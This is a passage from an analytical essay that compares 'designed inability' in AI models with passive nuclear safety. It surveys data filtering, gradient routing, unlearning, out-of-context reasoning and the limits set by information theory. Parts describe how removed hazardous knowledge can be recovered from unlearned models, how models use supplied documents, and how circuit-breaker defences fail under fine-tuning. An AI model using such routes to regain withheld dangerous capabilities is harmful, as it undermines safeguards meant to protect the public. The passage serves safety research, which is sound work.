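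Such results make it hard to say in general that passive systems are safer than active ones. Galushin and colleagues write that passive systems are generally regarded as more reliable. But the Italian research agency ENEA concluded from a comparative analysis that passive systems are about as safe as active ones or even less safe, because functional problems reduce their claimed advantage.

### Do the laws fail, or only the plant?

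The RMPS method requires a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The IAEA's 2014 volume identifies this as a weak point because analysts have neither clear rules nor validated data for choosing these distributions. When data are missing, they rely on expert judgement. If the experts have no reason to prefer any value, they may treat all values between a minimum and a maximum as equally likely.

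Engineers at India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre objected that this approach treats the pressure in a power plant as if it varied at random, like the diameter of a mass-produced pipe. Pressure departs from its proper value because a valve, pump or controller has malfunctioned. Their method therefore identifies the combinations of conditions that would defeat the passive system, traces each condition to the equipment that could cause it, and calculates the probability of failure from that equipment's records. On this view, natural circulation fails only after something else in the plant has failed.

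France's atomic energy commission (CEA), which took part in the RMPS project, disagreed at an IAEA meeting in 2006. Its representatives argued that a passive system can start under its design conditions and still not reach a safe state, because the physical processes interact in complex ways. It can also start outside those conditions and succeed. They therefore wanted the risk model to include a separate probability that the physical process fails. The meeting did not settle the disagreement, although the CEA thought parts of the two methods could be combined.

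The Indian objection is convincing for operating conditions such as pressure. It is weaker for friction and heat transfer, whose exact values nobody knows even when all the equipment is working. Engineers calculate both with formulas that contain fitted numbers, which may not hold for other kinds of flow. Huang and colleagues examined one such number, the von Kármán coefficient, which simpler simulations use to estimate how fluid moves near a pipe wall. Its standard value for pumped flow is 0.415, but they had to lower it to 0.367 to match a more detailed simulation of natural circulation. Only the simpler simulations are practical for a whole reactor, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the adjusted value would hold at that size.

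Experiments can narrow this uncertainty for a particular loop. Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, used data from NACIE, an Italian test loop about 9 metres tall in which a heater drives molten lead-bismuth by buoyancy. They adjusted four uncertain inputs, including the loop's resistance to flow and its heat loss to the room, until the model reproduced the measured temperatures and flow. The calibrated model had less bias and narrower error bands. The experimenters had inferred the flow from the heat balance, with an uncertainty of about 5 percent. The experiment supplied facts about this particular loop and left the equations for buoyancy unchanged.

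Both sides of the dispute agree that a passive system can fail to perform, and neither attributes such failures to a change in the law of gravity or in thermal expansion. They disagree about how much of the risk comes from faulty equipment and how much from imperfect models of working equipment.

### What regulators ask for

WENRA expects passive systems to be as safe as active ones. It acknowledges their advantages, such as needing fewer parts to change state and giving operators more time during a blackout, but it wants designers to prove reliability case by case. A passive system may work only within a narrow range of conditions, including conditions outside the system. Designers have to identify that range and show that a small departure from it will not cause a sudden loss of cooling, which regulators call a cliff-edge effect.

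The evidence has to cover the whole life of the plant. IRSN asks for a very good understanding of the physical phenomena, including those that could prevent the system from starting, and for proof that the computer models predict them reliably. This proof usually comes from reduced-scale tests, so designers also have to justify applying the results to a full-size reactor. WENRA asks for tests when the plant is commissioned and at intervals afterwards. It also wants operators to monitor the relevant conditions from day to day and write them into the plant's operating limits. Ageing also needs attention because it can slowly shift those conditions.

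Some of these tests are difficult to carry out. While a reactor is running normally, its operators can hardly recreate the hot steam that a passive containment-cooling system would have to condense after an accident. Some passive systems start with a squib valve, which is opened by a small explosive charge, and WENRA notes that firing such a valve to test it may destroy it. Evidence that the valve will work therefore has to come from other sources, such as tests of similar valves.

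People can still impair a system that needs no operator. A worker can leave a tool in a pipe during construction, or make a mistake during maintenance that later restricts the flow. WENRA asks designers to consider such errors and to give operators instruments that show whether the passive system is working. Those instruments usually need a reliable power source, as does the site lighting.

The AP1000, an American design, uses passive systems to keep the reactor safe for 72 hours without human intervention, but it also has active backup systems intended to make the passive ones operate less often. According to IRSN, these backups do not have to meet the same requirements as the passive systems, and accident studies leave them out. They may nevertheless run during a real accident and disturb the natural flow, for example by keeping the pressure up. The NRC staff's 1994 policy paper addressed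 how to regulate such backups in passive plants. WENRA points out that if active systems deal with most disturbances, the passive ones seldom operate, so engineers learn little from experience about how they perform.

IRSN also uses the AP1000 to show how layers of defence that are supposed to be separate can rely on the same physical process. The plant's containment-cooling system removes heat from the reactor core to prevent it from melting. If the core melts anyway, the same system has to protect the containment by the same process. IRSN therefore asks for very high confidence that the process will work in all the conditions that either layer may face.

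### The corrected premise

The first premise therefore needs rewording:

> Passive safety earns credit because well-characterised physical laws guarantee a mechanism within a configuration that engineers have specified, verified and tested.

The flow depends on the configuration, which includes open valves, clear pipes, cool surroundings and no trapped gas. Without these conditions, gravity still pulls on the water, but the water may not cool the fuel. Tests are necessary because calculations can leave out a mechanism, as the BWRX-300 study left out trapped gas, and because some numbers in the equations come from experiments.

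This weakens any version of the argument in which only passive safety is unconditional. Both passive safety and designed inability hold only under certain conditions, and in a reactor much of the work is maintaining those conditions. A plant should get little credit for a well-understood cooling loop if it has a badly maintained valve.

The law still provides something that inspection and testing alone could not. It identifies many of the conditions that matter and lets engineers calculate the effect of departing from them. Doubling the resistance, for example, reduces the flow by a fifth. For designed inability, a developer would likewise need to fix the conditions under which a model runs and also be able to calculate how much of the missing capability a given change in those conditions would restore.

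## How is a model made to lack knowledge, and how is the absence checked?

The argument's second premise, that designed inability depends on a model not having learned certain knowledge, is literally true of only some models. If a developer lets a model learn the knowledge and suppresses it afterwards, the knowledge may still be in the parameters.

Each time a model in training predicts a token, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, one training step changes them by

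$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_t$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In ordinary training $m_t$ is 1 for every token. If a developer sets it to 0 for some token, the model learns nothing from predicting that token. Most ways of preventing knowledge come down to choosing which tokens get a 0, and for which parameters.

### Deleting whole texts

Document filtering removes entire texts from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on weapons-related biology. The team started with 15,231 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology and had a language model pick out scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing. After further pruning, 6,178 terms remained. The team flagged any document containing at least two of them, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

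The strong filter deleted every suspect document. A weaker version ran the suspect documents through a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled texts, and kept those classified as harmless. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on all the text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked instructions. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total, so shorter training could not explain a gap in those models' knowledge.

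The usual test for the missing knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions about biology relevant to weapons, and a model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. Three other language models all answered 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so the team dropped those and kept 868. The team also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the options don't appear side by side. The model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability, after adjusting for length.

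| Model | Fill-in questions | Multiple choice | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter (keywords only) | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 25.7% | 35.3% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

Guessing on 1,076 questions gives an expected score of 25 percent, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the filtered models' fill-in scores look like guesswork. But their multiple-choice scores, at 35 percent on 868 questions, are about seven standard errors above chance. Some of that excess may come from shortcuts that survived the pruning and some from knowledge that the filter missed, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

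The team ruled out another explanation, that filtering had left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. It trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 additional question documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

The unfiltered model was weak. The team trained it only until it scored 50 percent on the full public benchmark, and it beat chance by 11 points on the fill-in questions. The filter therefore removed most of a small amount of knowledge. WMDP-Bio also tests knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a laboratory project, so a score at chance is evidence about only one part of the danger.

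### Deleting single words

Filtering out whole documents is wasteful when a long, otherwise harmless text contains one dangerous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, compares this method with filtering individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

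Each token has to be labelled as medical or not, and a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical when at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced some response, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder over a whole training corpus would take too much computation, so they trained a smaller classifier to reproduce its labels.

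A medical token can then be filtered out in two ways. Loss masking sets $m_t$ to 0 but leaves the token in the text, so the model still reads it when predicting later tokens and may learn something about medicine from it. Removal sets $m_t$ to 0 and also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in sentences.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens they filtered from 3 to 50 percent. At the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did, so it removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more biology. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology and had no measurable effect on other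 subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, reaching a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine.

Writing answers to common health questions was a harder test than picking them from a list. Another language model graded the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers about tenfold according to one of the paper's figures and up to twentyfold according to another. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

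Those models could still recognize medicine as a topic. A simple classifier reading their internal activity could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. After training to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model is separating words it has trained on from words it has not. This fits their finding that filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. It is also convenient for developers, who can train a model to decline questions on a subject it has learned almost nothing about.

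### Confining knowledge to parts that can be cut out

Gradient routing lets the dangerous text into training but controls where the network stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sets aside some of a network's parameters for the unwanted subject. For text on that subject, $m_t$ in the equation above is 0 or close to it for the ordinary parameters and 1 for the reserved ones. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters.

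This method is attractive because the labels need not be complete. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also aligned with that dimension, although their updates had not been routed there. The researchers call this absorption. Once part of the network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update that part too.

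Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of the knowledge to be removed leaks outside the part of the network reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they cut out the reserved part, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although the unlabelled text contained 144 million. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

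Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Filtering out only the biology articles leaves the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry, but filtering those out too removes the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Routing gave a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on other subjects, and used about 5 or 6 percent more computation. They caution that their models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so loss is their only evidence that the biology was removed.

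A newer version gives each sensitive subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a single training run of this kind closely approximates a set of separately filtered models. According to the researchers' summary, this holds from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The aim is to give trusted users a module that others do not get. But the knowledge still exists, and its absence for everyone else depends on the developer withholding the module. This is a control argument, and it becomes an inability argument if the developer deletes the module before publishing the model.

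### Removing knowledge after training

One common unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), further trains a finished model to shift its internal activity on hazardous text toward a random direction while keeping its activity on other text the same. The model then answers hazardous questions badly.

That procedure does not require the knowledge to disappear. Further training only has to lower the loss the developer has set, and the loss falls as soon as the hazardous text stops producing useful activity, even if the facts behind it remain. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found that it hardly changed through the first two-thirds of the layers, diverging sharply only near the output. The paper concludes that the deeper encoding of the knowledge survives "largely intact". This evidence is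 indirect, because a small difference in activity can matter a great deal. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes one way knowledge could survive unlearning, which is that unlearning changes the information attention components gather from earlier tokens, so less of the target knowledge reaches the output.

Recovering the knowledge is more direct evidence that unlearning hid it rather than removed it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) attacked models after several kinds of unlearning and recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, in cases where unlearning had left other abilities largely intact. Filtering avoids this problem because the model never trains on the removed data, so there is no hidden knowledge to recover. Someone who wants the knowledge in a filtered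 model has to supply it, in the prompt or through further training.

A developer could also build a model for one narrow field through distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer would restrict those outputs to, say, medical diagnosis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, lists this approach as exploratory. It is unclear how well it would stop a model from reconstructing harmful abilities, and each field would need its own model. Distillation can also fix weaknesses in unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* cites experiments by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which students of up to 500 million parameters trained on filtered data had robustly suppressed abilities.

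### What gets past the filter

In a test, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents. It caught so many because it was broad, and only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The paper's random sample of terms from the list includes "memory b cells" and "firefly luciferase", which are common in harmless biology.

A miss rate of about 2 percent can let through many documents if the corpus is large. If a corpus held a million relevant documents, the list would miss about 18,000, roughly three-quarters as many as the 24,453 papers in the specialised collection behind WMDP-Bio. The real number could be higher or lower, because the test documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, while dangerous facts on the web may also appear in forum posts or transcripts.

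Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens. One remedy is to filter more aggressively, removing a lot of harmless text to catch nearly all of the medical text. A large enough model can relearn much of the harmless material from what is left, though Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas.

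Better labels would not solve everything, because a classifier finds text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at it. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves an ability without containing any of the relevant knowledge, citing work by Grosse and colleagues (2023) on tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. A filter for weapons biology could work as designed and still let such text through every time.

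GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is an early example of a model learning a skill from very little text. Radford and his colleagues trained it on English documents, some of which happened to quote a phrase or two of French, and they could still get basic French out of it. A filter that judged whole documents would probably have classed most of the pages containing French as English.

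Filtered training data is harder to check than a reactor valve, which an inspector can see is open or closed. The pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents. Its developers could specify the filter precisely, but the corpus was so large that they could check the result only by sampling the text and testing the finished model.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. Both groups suspected that a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it.

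To reconcile this with its own results, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can block precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, because that knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. A tendency, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can still show it after the worst examples are removed. Rathi and Radford explain their refusal results in a similar way. A model that has never trained on medical vocabulary can recognise it as unfamiliar, but the words in a toxic sentence are mostly ordinary ones that the model has seen many times elsewhere.

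This is still a hypothesis. It rests on comparing models that different teams trained on different data, and the team tested only one side of it at scale. It also doesn't clearly cover skills. Breaking into a computer, for example, draws on general programming ability as well as particular facts, and neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Rathi and Radford tried to filter out anything like that. If the hypothesis is right, this kind of designed inability can address dangers that depend on specialist facts, but mostly not those that depend on how a model behaves.

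### What developers disclose

Companies have said publicly that they filter their training data, but they have rarely explained how. *Deep Ignorance* cites statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and finds that none gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use "basic" filtering as part of their safety work.

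*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a more recent example, describes removing duplicate text, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal information during pretraining. Beam's developer left filtering for specific harms to future training. The steps it took protect privacy and decency, but they would not support a claim that the model lacks knowledge of weapons.

Anthropic, which supported the research on removable modules, says it has not used them in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The Frontier Model Forum says developers are cautious about filtering in general partly because much of the relevant science is also useful for vaccines, medicine and computer defence, and removing all of it would make a model much less useful to legitimate users. It says developers currently rely more on safeguards applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more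 reliably.

Secrecy about filtering is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its code, its models and its filter's error rates, and held back only the text it had removed. If a company published comparable figures, an outside reviewer could at least estimate how much of the target text the filter had probably missed.

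## Can a model infer or look up what was left out?

A filter deletes text that states a fact, but the fact may still follow from text it kept. A model might piece the fact together from scattered hints during training, or reason its way to it when someone asks. It might also read the fact in a document supplied with the question. None of this requires changing the finished model's parameters. How far the third premise holds here depends mostly on whether the missing knowledge can be inferred from other knowledge.

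### Piecing a fact together from hints

Out-of-context reasoning is drawing a conclusion from facts scattered through the training data when none of them are in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studied it as a possible problem for censoring training data. If a developer deleted every statement of a hazardous fact, hints might remain in other text, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures, and a model might combine them to infer the fact.

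In the best-known experiment, researchers hid five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on statements of the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. They used fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining because it let them control exactly what the model read about the hidden cities. Three accurate distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe, so the roughly 5,000 examples per city were together more than enough to identify it, although no single example was. When asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56 percent of the time. It could not write out any reasoning before answering, so nobody reading its output would have seen the inference.

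The other tasks gave more mixed results:

- **Coins.** The models trained on single coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90 percent confidence. The models seldom stated the bias correctly, but the probabilities they assigned let the team sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by the coin they had trained on.
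- **Functions.** After training on single input-output pairs, the models could write code for most of the simple functions, even x + 883, but struggled with formulas that both multiply and add.
- **Parity.** The models saw only whether sums of hidden variables were odd or even. They gave the correct value of a variable 80 percent probability on average.
- **Unlabelled mixtures.** When the examples came from two functions and carried no labels, the models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

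Results also varied with the question's wording and between training runs. The paper concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in settings that matter for safety, where the hidden facts would be much more complicated. Real training text also mixes the hints with irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, and both models are now several generations old.

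### Plain facts that models fail to combine

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found almost no such ability. The researchers invented people with names like "XenoGlimmer" and fine-tuned models on these people's birth years and on who shared a birth year with whom. Once a model answered over 90 percent of questions about these facts correctly, they asked it for something the facts implied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a 13-billion-parameter model.

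| What the model had to infer | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from both years | 50 | 50.8 | 100 |
| A birth year, from someone else's year and a "same year" link | 5 | 5.0 | 100 |
| A "same year" link, from two other links | 50 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

Neither placing the related facts side by side in the training text nor training on worked examples of the inference helped much. Training the model to write down the relevant facts before answering raised the score on the first task to 93.5 percent. It did not help with the second task, because the model never recalled the right person to look up.

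The city model may have done better because it had thousands of examples that all pointed to one place and already knew a great deal about Paris. Hu and colleagues' invented people each had only a few facts attached, and nothing the model had learned earlier could help.

Later tests mostly support the sceptical result. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. The first always answers in German, the second gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third favours words beginning with a vowel. They then showed GPT-4o sample replies and asked it to name the chatbot. It could identify the German-speaking chatbot but struggled with the other two, and seeing vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to give the right name than seeing none.

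Models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models seven short sentences: three birth years, three "same year" links and a question. Guessing scores 33.3 percent. Transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, and most of their gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Models scored much higher in Hu and colleagues' tests, possibly because each prompt held only the facts needed for the question, so no other birth years competed for attention. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often identifies the connecting person or thing in its early layers, but its later layers then fail to use it.

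The clearer successes of 2025 concern models' behaviour. As *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts, models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that the code they write is insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it lived in that century. Similarly, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose risky options and then described themselves as risky. In each case, one theme ran through the entire training set. A weapons filter, by contrast, targets specific facts, and the data left after filtering probably contains few hints about any one of them.

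A filtered model is therefore unlikely to assemble a dangerous procedure silently during training. But *Connecting the Dots* and the basic tests by Hu and colleagues required an immediate answer, while current models can write out long chains of reasoning first. The jump to 93.5 percent suggests that doing so can help a lot when a model can recall each fact separately.

### Forgetting whatever implies a fact

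For explicit reasoning, it matters less which facts a developer has removed than which facts the remaining ones imply. Logicians call a set of facts, together with everything that follows from them under given rules, its deductive closure. If $K$ is the set of facts a model holds, $R$ the set of rules and $U$ the set of facts removed, then a fact $k$ is beyond the reach of deduction only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

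where $\Omega$ stands for the closure. Removing a fact for good means removing enough of what implies it.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning and illustrate it with a fictitious family. Suppose a model no longer contains the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still contains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, it can deduce the missing fact from the rules of kinship. They trained four models on facts about 100 fictitious people, using a dataset with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 kinship rules. Removing one relationship could require removing more than ten others.

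The team tested four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. The methods could remove a target alone without much damage. But to stop the model from deducing the target, they also had to remove other facts, and none could remove at least 80 percent of those while keeping at least 80 percent of the rest. The best result kept only 77 percent.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise on much larger models, with facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still remember who their parents are, and could infer the relationship from that. For the 100 best-connected facts that each model knew, the team found around 30 chains of reasoning per fact. They used five methods to remove every supporting fact they had found from a 31-billion-parameter model. After two of these methods,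 the model no longer gave its earlier answer to any of the neighbouring questions and scored zero on a general reasoning test.

Their remedy is to remove a minimal set of facts that breaks every known chain of inference. With one of those two methods, this preserved about 90 percent of the neighbouring answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 0.55 out of 1, when they removed the target alone, to 0.69. With the other large model, average forgetting fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The score measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting facts drops, so it indicates whether the facts needed for an inference remain, but not whether the model would make that inference.

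These experiments removed facts from finished models, but the same reasoning applies to text filtered out of the training data. Filtering out a whole subject breaks many chains of inference at once, which is an advantage over removing facts one by one. The remaining chains run through neighbouring subjects that developers want to keep, as Rathi and Radford kept biology in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Even a stray sentence in a harmless document can supply a missing step.

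A chain of inference can include negative statements. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for recovering deleted facts through logic, includes elimination among its rules: if one of two statements must be true and the first is false, the second is true. A filter that removes the successful recipe but keeps the reports of failed ones may leave enough information to infer the successful one this way.

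In mathematics, it is impossible to remove everything from which a model could infer a missing result. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes testing scientific discovery by first making a model forget a known result, including every paraphrase of it, the building blocks that entail it, and any chain of reasoning that would reconstruct it. A theorem's building blocks include the axioms it follows from, so a developer who applied this literally would have to delete those too. When a model proves a theorem that nobody has published, no filter could have removed the proof from its training data, because no text contained it. This is strong evidence against designed inability in subjects where reasoning alone settles the answer, but it is not evidence about facts that people can discover only by experiment.

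### Reading the answer in a supplied document

Supplying the missing text is much easier than inferring it. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write a multiple-choice question on each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts unaided, and hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the "closed-book" version, and saw the abstract as well in the "open-book" version.

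The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and find the answer in it. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore use whatever dangerous material the tool finds.

*Deep Ignorance* replies that the person using such a model could have run the search without it, so the model adds little. That is convincing when one page contains the answer, as in this test. It is less convincing when the user would not know what to search for, or when the task is to combine and explain twenty papers. The open-book test did not measure either of those.

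The team found that one defence, circuit breaking, worked on the open-book questions. It trains a finished model further so that dangerous text scrambles the model's internal activity. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. However, every model's defences failed when the team combined supplied passages with fine-tuning.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. The company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, who would then get help that the general public would not.

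### An attempt to teach false biology

The same team tried to go beyond keeping its models ignorant by teaching them false biology. It had Claude rewrite the collection of specialised papers behind WMDP-Bio in two ways. The subtler version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with plausible but incorrect ones. The cruder version kept each passage's subject but filled the rest with high-school vocabulary about cells, so one sample describes the anthrax bacterium as a virus. The team mixed these documents into the final phase of pretraining.

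The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real subject under later fine-tuning, but overall they gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, which surprised the team because false documents should not teach correct biology.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and style of biology, and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the test questions. It also suggests that rewriting each document separately may have produced no coherent set of false beliefs. Some truth may also have survived the rewriting. The instructions for the subtler version told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged, and a passage with its advanced details altered can still show correctly which subjects are related. In any case, a higher score doesn't necessarily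 mean that the models had learned dangerous facts.

### What no amount of reasoning can recover

The strongest reply to this is that some facts cannot be inferred from any others. Someone who knows only that Ann was born in the same year as Bob, and Bob in the same year as Carl, cannot work out the year. Hu and colleagues had to avoid such cases when designing their questions.

Information theory makes the point general. Let $S$ be a fact, $T$ the text that remains after filtering, $M$ the model trained on it and $A$ the model's answer. The fact can affect the model only through the text, and the answer only through the model:

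$$S \to T \to M \to A$$

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that, in such a chain,

$$I(S;A) \le I(S;M) \le I(S;T)$$

Processing cannot create information about $S$. If the remaining text contains none, the model's answer can be no better than a guess, however large the model is and however long it reasons.

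Suppose a laboratory locks a safe with a code of 40 random bits, so there are $2^{40}$ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. If a filter deletes every mention of the code from the training data, any model trained on the rest has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing it on the first try. If the filter misses an email that gives 30 of the bits, only 1,024 possibilities remain.

Now suppose that a filter deletes every statement of how long a satellite takes to circle the Earth at a height of 400 kilometres. Textbooks still give the formula

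$$P = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM_E}}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the Earth's centre, about 6,771 kilometres, and $GM_E$, the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass, is about $3.99 \times 10^{14}$ cubic metres per second squared. The answer is about 92 minutes. The filter has removed the sentence but none of the information, so the inequality offers no protection at all.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala draw a similar line in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They distinguish arbitrary facts, whose truth the training data doesn't settle, such as a stranger's birthday, from systematic ones, such as the result of a sum. They prove that for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things are true) must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This is because many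 facts seen only once imply many more never seen, and the model cannot tell these from plausible inventions. The theorem gives no statistical reason for such errors about systematic facts. If a filter removed an arbitrary fact completely, the model could therefore invent an answer but not pick out the true one.

The data-processing inequality is as dependable as any law behind passive cooling, and like those laws, it protects only under certain conditions. The remaining text must carry no information about the omitted fact, which is hard to check in a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. The model must also have no other source of information about the fact. A search tool violates this second condition, and so does a user who tries the model's suggestions and reports which ones worked, because each result adds information that the text lacked.

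The inequality also sets only an upper limit on what a model can infer. Hu and colleagues' models had all the information they needed to name a birth year and still failed. A filtered model may therefore be less able than the theorem allows. But a developer can demonstrate that additional inability only through testing, and better reasoning could reduce it.

### Which kind is dangerous know-how?

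A model can probably infer some of what was left out, but not all of it. One sample question from WMDP-Bio asks which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Someone who has not read the results would have to repeat the experiment or guess. Another asks for a difficulty in building genetic tools for large viruses, which someone with general training in biology might reason out. An organism's genetic sequence is largely an accident of evolution, so it can't be deduced from a textbook. Flaws in a computer program, by contrast, follow from the code, which the user can supply.

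Much practical chemistry and biology lies somewhere between. The laws of physics may determine in principle how a reaction will go, but most outcomes take too much computation to predict, so laboratories find them by trial. The inequality doesn't protect this kind of knowledge, because the answers are implicit in the textbooks. The difficulty of the calculation does protect it, but less so as models improve. General knowledge can also narrow a thousand possibilities to ten, which a capable laboratory can then test.

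Nobody seems to have measured how large each share is. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on the fill-in questions, which suggests that they reconstructed very little from the remaining biology. But these models were small and weakly trained, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning. In a more informative experiment, biologists would sort the questions by whether general biology could answer them, and larger filtered models would then try both sets with time to reason. If scores rose with model size only on the questions that general biology could answer, a developer could claim lasting ignorance of the rest, though only for models without access to documents.

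## How much training puts the missing knowledge back?

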